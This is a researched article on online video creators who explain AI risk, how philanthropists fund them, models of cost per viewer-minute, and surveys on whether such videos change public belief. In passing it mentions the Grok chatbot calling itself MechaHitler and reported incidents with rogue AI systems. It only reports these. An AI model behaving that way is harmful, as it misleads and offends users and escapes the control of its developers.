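# YouTube and online creators on AI risk, and the case for funding them

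## Who makes the videos and who pays for them

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe. People in the field fear that companies will build systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control them. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* lists misuse, accidents and loss of control among the dangers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest philanthropic funder. The gravest fears concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many specialists do not share them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

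Philanthropic funders began to pay for online videos about AI risk in the late 2010s. At first they mostly wanted to increase the number and skill of people working on AI safety, which is usually called field-building. Open Philanthropy first paid for animated videos in 2021, through a call for outreach projects that would enlarge the community of people trying to prevent global catastrophes. Since 2025, new money has also gone into videos meant to shift public opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the AI safety movement's wealthy donors had spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The public was still largely unmoved. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among their possible concerns about AI, behind job losses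 and damage to human relationships.

### The three main producers

Robert Miles makes technical explainers for his own YouTube channel and also appears on Computerphile, a larger channel about computer science. His subjects there have included logical uncertainty (how to reason about conclusions one has not yet had time to work out) and corrigibility. Miles coined the latter term, which describes an AI system that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. He aims his videos at people with some technical background who might one day research such problems. He also helps AI safety organizations with their videos and media work.

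Rational Animations makes animated films for YouTube. Many are about AI and its risks, and others are about rationality, future technology and effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and much of the money in this field comes from it. The channel's main writer, who signs as Writer, also lists *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?*, a film made jointly with the campaign group ControlAI. The channel's largest known funder has earmarked its grants for animation, which is expensive.

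AI in Context is the newest of the three. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that address major world problems, launched it in 2025 after more than a decade of articles, newsletters and long podcasts. Aric Floyd presents the videos and announced the channel with a colleague, Chana. The channel mainly makes long documentary stories, with shorter clips for Instagram and TikTok. The first film retold *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that ends either in human extinction or in an extreme concentration of power. Chana and Floyd said they chose a story because they thought a film on why AI might pose an existential risk would depend on viewers who already trusted the channel, whereas a good story could hold people who had never heard of it. They wanted to reach thoughtful people who follow AI news lightly and have not decided what to make of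 it. The channel also aims to tell viewers what they can do about the risks.

### The grant record

Miles and Rational Animations have depended on different funders. Miles's money came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund run by EA Funds, which pools donations within the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy supported Rational Animations. The main grants were these:

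| Recipient | Funder | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles | LTFF | 2019 | $39,000 |
| Robert Miles | LTFF | 2020 | $60,000 |
| Robert Miles | LTFF | 2022 | $82,000 |
| Robert Miles | LTFF | 2023 | $121,575 |
| Rational Animations | Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $285,000 (two grants) |
| Rational Animations | Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $1,000,000 |
| Rational Animations | Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $1,495,355 (first published as $2,980,355) |

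The four grants to Miles total $302,575, which fits the figure of roughly $300,000 in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* Marcus Abramovitch, who allocates grants for the charitable funding platform Manifund, collected the costs of a number of channels to compare them. He took the figure for Miles from the Donations List Website, a public database of gifts.

Rational Animations' finances are harder to reconstruct. After the two grants in 2021, Open Philanthropy gave it $1,000,000 in May 2023. For 2024, Open Philanthropy first announced €2,740,000 over two years. The current entry, Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* (2024), lists €1,370,000 over the same two years, with only a note that the amount changed in January 2025. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who are also Open Philanthropy's main funders.

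Abramovitch started from the revised grants, added $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund (the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022) and allowed about a tenth more for smaller donors, which gave a total of about $3.5 million. Rational Animations then told him that its grants from all sources came to $4,395,132, so his estimate from public records had missed about a fifth of the money. Restoring the 2024 grant to its original size does not explain the gap, because the known grants would then exceed the channel's own total by about $270,000. Any calculation of what the channel's work costs should start from the channel's figure.

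No donor or grant specifically for the 80,000 Hours video program is on record. *Our donors* covers the whole organization, which had received about £45 million by January 2026. Coefficient Giving has given more than £20 million of that, including donations in 2025 and 2026, and no other donor has given more than £2 million. Coefficient Giving is therefore probably the main funder of the program's channel, AI in Context. Floyd told Abramovitch that the channel's first film cost about $126,000, including some $75,000 of staff time. The total is slightly more than the largest grant Miles received from the LTFF.

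Open Philanthropy also paid for work from Kurzgesagt, a German studio that makes animated science videos and whose channel was already famous. The funder's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* describes a two-year contract worth about $2.65 million, almost as much as all of Open Philanthropy's listed grants to Rational Animations combined. The contract covered translations and videos on topics relevant to effective altruism and humanity's long-run future, so only part of it can count as spending on AI.

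Some creators need little or no philanthropy. Abramovitch estimates that the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* earned about $500,000 over two years from sponsors and YouTube. But most of the channels he examined made no profit and relied on donations.

To compare what funders got for such different sums, Abramovitch proposed a common unit. A viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person. A quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM) is a viewer-minute multiplied by three ratings:

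QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Here Qa is a rating of the audience, where an average person scores 1 and more influential or promising viewers score higher. Qf is a rating of how well the video conveys its message and how important that message is, relative to the average Miles video. Qm is how much the evaluator agrees with the message, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two funders with different values can therefore score the same film differently, and a film that urges faster AI development could get a negative score. The unit measures exposure adjusted for quality, but not how much difference a video made compared with what would have happened without it.

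### Why the Long-Term Future Fund backed Miles

One commenter questioned the first grant to Miles, asking why the fund's managers or an existing research institute could not make such videos themselves, quickly and for much less. Another replied that writing good scripts and presenting them engagingly are rare skills, that Miles already had an audience, and that most organizations do this kind of work badly.

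Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grants, gave a fuller justification in 2019. He repeated it in EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020), where he treated the new grant largely as a renewal. He argued first that most of the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) belongs to computer science, and that AI safety is not primarily a moral or political position. Miles presents it that way to people whose profession it directly concerns, and Habryka was happy to endorse such outreach.

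Habryka also valued that Miles avoided politics. Miles described a set of interesting technical problems without dividing researchers into good and bad camps. This mattered because the people he hoped to interest included machine-learning researchers, who would not welcome being cast as villains.

The third consideration was that Miles wanted to interest future researchers and did not lower the quality of his explanations to get more views. He talked with researchers at organizations such as Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organization, about which concepts needed better explanations. EA Funds also published Habryka's view that Miles was the first skilled person in the existential-risk community to make videos full time, and so could help other organizations too.

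Habryka thought the grant could do harm if it succeeded and brought many newcomers into the field quickly. Coordination might become harder, bad ideas might spread, and people without enough background or talent might join. He thought this unlikely and trusted Miles to change course if it happened. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Habryka later included the $82,000 grant, a year's salary for making videos and podcasts, on a short list of grants he considered particularly good.

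These are reasons for funding a particular person with a particular audience. They do not easily apply to a campaign to reach millions of viewers or to get a law passed.

### Sponsorship, accelerators and fellowships

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, tries to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by informing the public and lawmakers about the risk of extinction. Its own YouTube channel has few viewers, so it pays established creators to cover the subject for their audiences. It sponsored an episode of SciShow, the science channel of the author and YouTube star Hank Green, and has worked on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". According to the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026), it published 14 videos between December 2024 and January 2026 with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers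 in total. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, also wants the public to take civic action. Campaigns of this kind rely on the call to action, a request in a video for viewers to do something specific, such as email a legislator.

A sponsor pays to reach a creator's audience, and the creator does not have to share the sponsor's beliefs. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans toward thinking it is silly to believe AI would kill everyone, though he takes the opposing views seriously.

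The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, works more like a conventional grantmaker. It launched a digital media accelerator in 2025. The accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026, FLI's head of communications told The Philadelphia Inquirer, and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. At that rate it would match the LTFF's total funding for Miles in about three months. In *Digital Media Accelerator*, FLI asks for creators who already have a following or a strong idea for reaching new audiences, and it particularly wants those who will make AI safety a regular part of their output. Explainer series, daily TikTok news, newsletters and podcasts all qualify. Creators must disclose the support. In September 2026 FLI announced that it would give priority to three topics: the industry's race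 to replace people and the alternatives to it, harms and incidents from advanced systems, and scenarios in which humans lose control.

The Frame Fellowship pays for training as well as content. One of its two co-founders describes it in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* as an answer to a shortage of people who could reach audiences outside the AI safety community. The other co-founder was Austin Chen of Manifund. The program chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants and brought them to San Francisco for eight weeks between January and March 2026. They received funding, studio space and advice from established creators, including Miles and AI in Context. During those weeks, 60% of each fellow's content had to deal with AI's impact on society. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, this could mean automation at work as well as catastrophe, and most of the fellows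 were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. One fellow, Janet Oganah, speaks mainly to women about AI and jobs.

According to the co-founder, 60% of the fellows went on to receive money, contracts or partnerships from organizations that included FLI, ControlAI, Seismic and BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. The organizers scheduled a second cohort for August to November 2026 and planned to place some fellows inside AI safety organizations to publicize the organizations' work. An individual creator's income can now look quite unlike Miles's. In *AI Safety YouTube channel*, the science video maker Petr Lebedev reports receiving $35,000 from FLI and $120,000 from BlueDot, the latter in effect an advertising budget for three videos to promote its courses.

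### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF, the fund that first supported Miles, no longer exists. Caleb Parikh, who led it, announced its closure on August 11, 2026, the same day a successor launched, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Since 2017 the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, and a little under 1% of that money went to Miles.

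In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, Parikh (2026) explains that the LTFF closed because its managers wanted to step back and other funders had built large programs for AI safety. He does not cite video as a reason. He also describes legal and reputational friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. Grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy or advocacy took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk. Independent video makers often fall into one of these categories, so other charities that want to pay them could well face the same difficulty.

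The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and a seed grant of about $0.9 million from the LTFF's remaining money. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, names technical AI safety and AI governance as the main focus, supported by field-building and forecasting. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* adds advocacy and gives a typical grant size of $10,000 to $150,000. Neither mentions video or other media. A creator could apply under field-building or advocacy, and every grant the LTFF made to Miles would fit the size range, but the fund has not committed to supporting this kind of work. Rational Animations' larger grants were well above that range.

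Most of the LTFF's balance, about $2.8 million, goes to existing applicants and other projects within its old remit, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka started. Evaluators there rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. If several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka expected the first round to distribute about $20 million. Individuals and companies may apply as well as charities, so independent creators can seek funding there.

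## What viewing and spending records show

YouTube counts views and watch time automatically, and most creators know roughly what they spent, so these records are the easiest evidence for a funder to get. The fullest set comes from the channel AI in Context. Chana Messinger, who heads 80,000 Hours' video program, published the costs and results of its first two long films in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). One, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, is the AI 2027 film. The other, *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one*, is about the days in July 2025 when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself MechaHitler.

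| | AI 2027 film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per watch hour | $0.11 | $0.42 |

The last row divides total cost by watch hours. Messinger gives $0.39 for the second film, which does not quite match her totals. Staff time is the least certain input. She estimated about 450 hours for the first film and assumed the same for the second without asking her colleagues again. Aric Floyd's earlier total for the first film, $126,000, includes almost the same direct costs, so it differs from Messinger's because they priced the team's hours differently. His total works out to $0.09 per hour of viewing.

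Both films have kept gaining viewers. 80,000 Hours reported in 2026 that the first had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million, which would bring the costs to about $0.10 and $0.37 per hour of viewing if the later viewers watched for as long as the earlier ones. The same announcement introduced a third film, on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The announcement came out with the film, so it gives no viewing figures for it. The cost per film has probably risen, because the third film took longer to make than the others and 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* records that the video staff had meanwhile doubled to four.

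These hours are cheap by 80,000 Hours' usual standards. In 2024 the organization spent $10.38 million in total and estimated that people spent 578,733 hours engaging with its content, which works out to about $18 per hour. The AI 2027 film alone drew more than twice as many hours. But $18 overstates what the organization pays for an hour with its articles and podcasts, because much of the $10.38 million paid for career advice and a job board, which aren't meant to generate viewing or reading time.

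An hour of video may also be worth much less than an hour spent reading the organization's website. Messinger wrote that video viewers are less likely to be in the target audience and probably engage less deeply, although more of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. She thought it reasonable to value an hour of video at anywhere from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour of reading. The first film therefore cost between about $0.34 and $34 per equivalent reading hour. She wrote that even at 1/300, the cost was toward the lower end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile in its other programs. For the second film, the range is about $1.25 to $125.

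Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and on sponsoring YouTube creators. The campaigns reached hundreds of millions of people and on average met or exceeded expectations, but an internal analysis then suggested that they were not attracting especially promising users cheaply enough. 80,000 Hours cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and chose to put more effort into content that spreads without advertising, beginning with video. It is still unknown whether the films attract more promising users than the advertisements did. Messinger wrote that the team lacked good data on who was watching or whether they changed their behavior, and told a commenter that it had not yet settled on a final measure of success.

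### What the next film would buy

Before releasing the AI 2027 film, the team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The average view lasted about nine and a half minutes. With that watch time and the same budget, the film would have cost about $20 per hour watched at 50,000 views and about $68 at 15,000. If an hour of video were worth a third as much as an hour of reading, that would be $61 to $203 for the equivalent of an hour of reading.

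The film did at least 178 times better than expected, and a funder cannot count on a repeat. In September 2025, before the second film, Messinger warned that people should expect a lot of regression to the mean, since an extreme result is usually followed by one closer to average. The second film cost slightly more and drew less than a third of the views, and its cost per hour was almost four times as high.

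Some of the first film's advantages were hard to repeat. Messinger thought the subject did well by default, since a BBC film on AI 2027 also did unusually well and another YouTuber's video about it did 8.1 times as well as her average. 80,000 Hours promoted the film in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people. The $160,000 does not include the cost of building that readership, which had roughly doubled during the years of heavy advertising.

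Other influences are hard to predict. Hank Green urged his followers to watch the MechaHitler film twice, yet Messinger could see no clear effect on its views. A video's thumbnail, the still image that represents it on YouTube, matters a great deal. 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes making dozens of versions per film, most of them after release, because the team finds it hard to tell beforehand which will work. The team once tested thumbnails with paid advertisements before a launch, but the results did not correlate well with how the thumbnails later performed.

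Still, both of AI in Context's films have passed a million views, so 50,000 would now be too low a forecast for the channel. In October 2025 Abramovitch pointed to a new film from another channel, Drew Spartz's AI Species, that was doing better than the AI 2027 film. The 50,000 forecast may be a better guide for a new creator. Jamie Harris noted in a comment on Abramovitch's analysis that any judgment of video as a whole also has to count the channels that failed. A list of established channels leaves out most of the money that was spent on videos almost nobody watched.

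The average cost of an hour of viewing, which is all spending divided by all hours viewed, can differ greatly from the marginal cost, which is what one more hour would cost. Before it had a video program, 80,000 Hours made and advertised two explainers of about ten minutes, on AI and on pandemics. It found that an additional hour of engagement cost about 100 times less with the videos than with its articles. Once it included the cost of making the videos, the average was only about 10 times lower, because the articles already existed. The AI explainer got 1.1 million views but only about 500 likes, while about 4% of the AI 2027 film's views led to a like. Advertising can add hours cheaply to a finished film, but the funder of a new one has to pay for production before knowing how many people will watch.

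### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen published their model in September 2025 as a first step toward an AI safety equivalent of GiveWell, which evaluates charities by cost-effectiveness. The model ranks channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar, which is viewing time multiplied by the three quality ratings and divided by cost.

Abramovitch used a script to collect view counts and video lengths from YouTube, and assumed that people watched 33% of each video unless the creator sent him better data. He counted unpaid work as a cost, at the creator's market rate, and subtracted advertising and sponsorship income.

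The ratings depend much more on judgment. Qa, the audience rating, is normally between 0.1 and 100, though an audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion. Abramovitch gave every channel at least 2, because people with internet access and time to watch videos are better off than the average person in the world. He gave Rational Animations 4 and Robert Miles 12. For Qf, the rating of how well the message gets across, an evaluator decides how many minutes of a video are worth one minute of an average Miles video. If four minutes are worth one, Qf is 0.25. Every channel other than Miles's scored 0.5 or less. For Qm, the agreement rating, an evaluator who most wants viewers to change careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a film that calls for a pause 0.5.

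On this scale, good channels produced about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. For comparison, Abramovitch estimated that promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about $0.03 for 15 seconds of viewing, or about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement also buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, which is 24 QAVM if its mostly American audience is rated 3. Paying people the average global income to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. None of these figures includes the cost of making the video.

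The gap between 8 and 300 is partly because only the second number includes quality ratings, so unadjusted minutes are a fairer comparison. By Messinger's totals, the AI 2027 film got about 525 viewer-minutes per dollar and the MechaHitler film about 144, both far more than advertising. If the AI 2027 film had drawn 15,000 to 50,000 views, it would have got between 1 and 3 viewer-minutes per dollar, and advertising an existing video would have been a better use of the money.

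Advertising is also an easy benchmark to beat. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works mainly through newspapers and magazines, estimated in a reply to Abramovitch that its articles get 254 minutes per dollar. He warned that his reader numbers relied mostly on circulation figures and might be too high. If his estimate is even roughly right, the best videos are not much cheaper per minute than the press.

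### Testing the model on Robert Miles

Miles had not answered Abramovitch's messages when the analysis came out, so his entry relied on estimates. Abramovitch used 31.6 million viewer-minutes and a cost of $1 million, assuming ten years of work at $100,000 a year. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000. YouTube recorded 46.4 million minutes on his own channel, and he used a modified version of the same script to estimate another 97.3 million for his AI videos on Computerphile. The total is 143.7 million, or 121.2 million without his earliest Computerphile work, which the grants had not paid for.

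Unadjusted viewer-minutes per dollar then depend on which minutes and costs one accepts:

| Viewing counted | Cost of $1 million | Cost of $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 31.6 million minutes | 32 | 105 |
| Miles's own channel, 46.4 million | 46 | 155 |
| With later Computerphile videos, 121.2 million | 121 | 404 |
| With all his AI videos on Computerphile, 143.7 million | 144 | 479 |

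From the first figure to the last is a roughly fifteenfold change, without touching any of the quality ratings.

Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles gave up while he worked without pay. It is reasonable to count that income when judging whether making the videos was a good use of resources. A donor asking what the grants bought could leave it out, but should then also leave out videos that Miles would have made without the grants. Parikh added that some of the LTFF's money had paid for other field-building projects that Miles started or supported, so the grants for videos came to less than $300,000.

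The $300,000 also leaves out part of the cost of the Computerphile minutes, because another channel produced those videos and had already built the audience. The highest figure therefore credits Miles's grants with viewing that other people helped pay for. Leaving Computerphile out entirely would be too strict, since those appearances probably account for most of the time people have spent watching him. Two estimates are more defensible than the extremes. Counting all the minutes at the full $1 million gives 144 per dollar, and counting only his own channel at $300,000 gives 155.

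### Disputes over data and ratings

The largest correction came from Michaël Trazzi, who makes a podcast called The Inside View and posts clips about AI on TikTok. He calculated 389 QAVM per dollar for his TikTok channel, compared with Abramovitch's 18. Trazzi said the viewer-minutes were too low by about a factor of ten. He also said he had spent four weeks on his grant at $2,000 a week, so the total cost was $8,000, not $24,000.

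Abramovitch refused to change the $26,000 cost, which valued Trazzi's 13 weeks of posting at Trazzi's own rate. If unpaid work didn't count, creators could improve their scores for a while by not paying themselves. With Trazzi's figure for minutes and the same cost, the result is about 120 QAVM per dollar, which is below the range for good channels but nearly seven times the published figure.

Trazzi also objected that the entry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast used 17 million views, the total for the institute's whole channel. The podcast had about 1 million, and about 12 million came from three short films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Abramovitch replied that he had deliberately counted the whole channel and was waiting for the institute's data. The $500,000 cost he used seemed to Trazzi to cover only the podcast, which would make the score far too high. The 33% assumption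 may also have inflated podcasts' scores, since Trazzi's own most-viewed episodes averaged 12%.

The quality ratings could change the results just as much. Abramovitch's ratings for Trazzi's YouTube channel multiplied to 0.2, while Trazzi's own came to 2.7. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, agreed that 0.2 was unreasonable, since such a specialized channel would attract people already interested in the subject. He thought the 0.1 for TikTok might be fair. Chen said he and Abramovitch expected people to disagree about quality, and that they trusted the relative rankings more than any particular value for a QAVM. Later, in *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, Trazzi set out the criteria he thought were missing. He has also proposed counting the actions that videos lead to.

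### Long films, short clips and slow starts

In the model, the hundredth minute someone watches counts as much as the first. Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, even though the hour produces more viewer-minutes (240 million against 200 million). He argued that short clips scored low because of the choice of unit, so their scores could not show that they were a poor investment.

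Abramovitch accepted that value per minute declines somewhat but thought the decline was small. He would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to Kaufman's 100 million, and asked when anyone had last acted because of a one-minute video. Michael Dickens thought the decline was steep and suggested valuing each view by the logarithm of the minutes watched. That would make the short introduction in Kaufman's example worth about four times as much as the long film.

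Advertising rates give a little evidence on this. Spartz reported that views of short clips earn 10 to 100 times less than views of longer videos, which supports Abramovitch's doubts about clips. His 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute video about $4, so the longer video earned less than twice as much per view for four times the length. Advertisers care about sales, and two videos are a small sample, but the figures are also consistent with value declining over the course of a long video.

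Dickens then ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, ahead of AI in Context with 36 and AI Species with 35. When Dickens instead used the geometric mean of views and viewer-minutes, AI in Context and AI Species led and the TikTok account fell to fifth. Funders who want to introduce many people to the subject would therefore choose differently from those who want to hold an audience's attention.

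Rational Animations ranked near the bottom by either measure. Trazzi was surprised that it came eighth, given its high production quality and the most views on the list, and he thought Miles's audience rating was too high by comparison. He believed people named Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and showed his face. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people which creators they watched or liked, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. This is some evidence that Miles reached future researchers, but an informal poll is weak evidence of a channel's value to the general public. Abramovitch attributed Rational Animations' low rank mainly to its spending, which exceeded that of all the other channels combined. The channel was also eighth before he applied any quality ratings.

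Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview and debate channel Doom Debates, objected that the model compares a new project's first-year costs with its first-year audience, so a channel with ten years of growth will look better even if the new one is the better investment. Abramovitch replied that every creator would argue for faster future growth, which would introduce a lot of bias. He therefore measured only past results, but he advised funders to consider growth rates when deciding on grants.

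Dickens had placed Doom Debates last in all three of his rankings, but agreed that they probably undervalued it, because most of its expected value came from the chance of a breakthrough. He proposed forecasting each channel's next video from its growth and from how much its past results varied, with more confidence in channels that had published many videos. In September 2025, this method would have given a fairly firm estimate for Miles and a much less certain one for AI in Context, which had a single hit.

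## Whether watching changes what people believe

YouTube's records of what people do on the site are a poor guide to what they understand or believe. The AI 2027 film drew about 35,000 comments, and 97.3% of the people who clicked like or dislike chose like. But few viewers clicked either button, and only 0.4% of views led to a comment, so neither number describes a typical viewer. On average people watched 29% of the film, and many must have left before reaching either of its endings.

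Watch time has a similar weakness, because someone can watch a whole video and disagree with all of it, and those minutes count as much as anyone else's. Messinger noted that some commenters called the film alarmist, and others thought language models were just prediction tools that could never become superintelligent. Abramovitch's ratings of how well each channel conveyed its message don't solve the problem either, because they came from watching a lot of AI safety videos and discussing them with other people, not from testing viewers.

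### The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has tried to measure belief directly. *Paper Summary* (Otto 2023) describes the Observatory's first study, by Alexia Georgiadis. In December 2022 she surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each of ten groups of 50 saw one item. Three groups watched a clip of Elon Musk's warnings, a video by the YouTube entertainer PewDiePie, or a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears. The other seven read articles from outlets such as Vox, The Washington Post and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

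Before and after seeing an item, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Georgiadis counted the item as effective for anyone who added AI to the list or moved it up. The share of participants who did so ranged from 26% to 64% across groups and averaged 40%. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

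The videos had a larger effect than the articles, by 4.8% on average. But with only three videos, one strong video could explain much of the difference, and a commenter called the CNN clip especially effective. Another pointed out that most of that clip is an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, a very good speaker, and that the effect of an article about Hawking was unremarkable. None of the three videos came from Miles, Rational Animations or AI in Context.

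The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes a second study, from April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven items. These are the results for six of them:

| Item | Added AI or moved it up | Rise in average extinction estimate (points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time (Eliezer Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
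| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |

Both a video and an article came from Fox News, and neither was clearly more effective. The video raised extinction estimates more than the article did, but raised concern slightly less. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the other outlets, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox, and the Observatory suggested that trusted sources persuade better. That is plausible, but the items also differed in content and length. The groups were also small: with 50 people in each, the gap between 52% and 48% is two people.

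The Observatory's founder has since given an average "persistent conversion rate" of 22% and estimated that the group's work has converted about 1.8 million people. He describes conversion as changing one's mind about whether AI is an existential risk, but someone who moved AI from third place to second also counts.

The word "persistent" is harder to justify. Otto wrote that the first study had not investigated how long the effect lasted, and the second measured only short-term effects. He cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. The Existential Risk Observatory had already used that fraction for newspaper op-eds when it set its targets for 2022. Half of the first study's 40% is 20%, so the 22% is probably an immediate result that the Observatory roughly halved. It is not evidence that anyone who watched a YouTube video still held the new belief a month later.

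### The limits of asking before and after

Neither study had a control group, so there is no way to know how many participants would have changed their answers anyway. The scoring also counts everyone whose answer moved toward AI as affected and everyone else as unaffected, including people who moved the other way, so random changes would look like success. Vasco Grilo raised a version of this objection in a comment, and Otto replied that the full paper also compares averages.

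The survey also asked participants to name extinction risks just after they had seen something about AI and extinction, so some may have repeated what was fresh in their minds or guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. They were paid to finish an item that many people would have scrolled past at home. Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific users, without reweighting, are unusually liberal and educated, and 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

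*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event that combined a talk with a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This was also an unusual audience, since its members had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than the general public. The shift was largest among people who knew least about the subject, which is encouraging for films aimed at newcomers, but this study had no control group either.

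Noah Wilson got a similarly large response in a pilot study. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

### Randomized experiments

A randomized experiment can isolate a message's effect by showing it to some people and something unrelated to others. Nobody appears to have published one on the films of Miles, Rational Animations or AI in Context, and the closest experiments used other material.

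The largest experiments, by Hoes and Gilardi, had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. People who encountered existential-risk narratives became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. This is good evidence that such messages can change what people worry about, and it weakens the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present problems. A funder can't learn from these results how much a 30-minute film adds to the effect of a headline, or how long the concern lasts.

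A less formal survey found a much smaller effect. Katja Grace and Nathan Young showed members of the American public a range of arguments that AI is dangerous (Grace 2024, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*). A machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, gives an average increase of 1.3% in the perceived likelihood of existential risk. When the arguments came with counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. Whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons also made a significant difference.

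The shift in belief among the Observatory's participants was about five times as large, so it is risky to treat either number as the effect of a video. The result with counterarguments may better reflect ordinary viewing, since people on YouTube can read hostile comments or go straight to a rebuttal.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarizes an Oxford master's dissertation that tested different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for raising people's sense of the risk. Conveying that regulation could work seemed even more important for winning support for it. A film that only frightens people may therefore win less support for regulation than its effect on their fears would suggest.

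The missing study would not be hard to design. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts each read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth, the baseline, was a WIRED article about AI that avoided existential risk. A researcher could randomly assign viewers to watch either an AI in Context film or an ordinary technology documentary, then question them again a few months later.

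### What the public worries about

Awareness of the risk has grown since the first of these studies. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tracks how many Americans name AI, unprompted, among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest poll, in 2026. Each poll surveyed 300 Prolific users, so the margin of error is about five points either way, and chance alone probably doesn't explain the latest rise.

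The Observatory cautions that some participants do not take the questions seriously and that the 34% means little on its own. It thinks the recent rise may have come from faster AI progress and a summer of heavily reported incidents with rogue AI systems. The AI 2027 film came out during the period these polls cover, but so did a great deal of news, and a national trend cannot show how much any channel contributed.

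People can also be aware of a risk without caring about it. The Seismic Foundation's *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper offers three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they can't connect extinction to their own lives.

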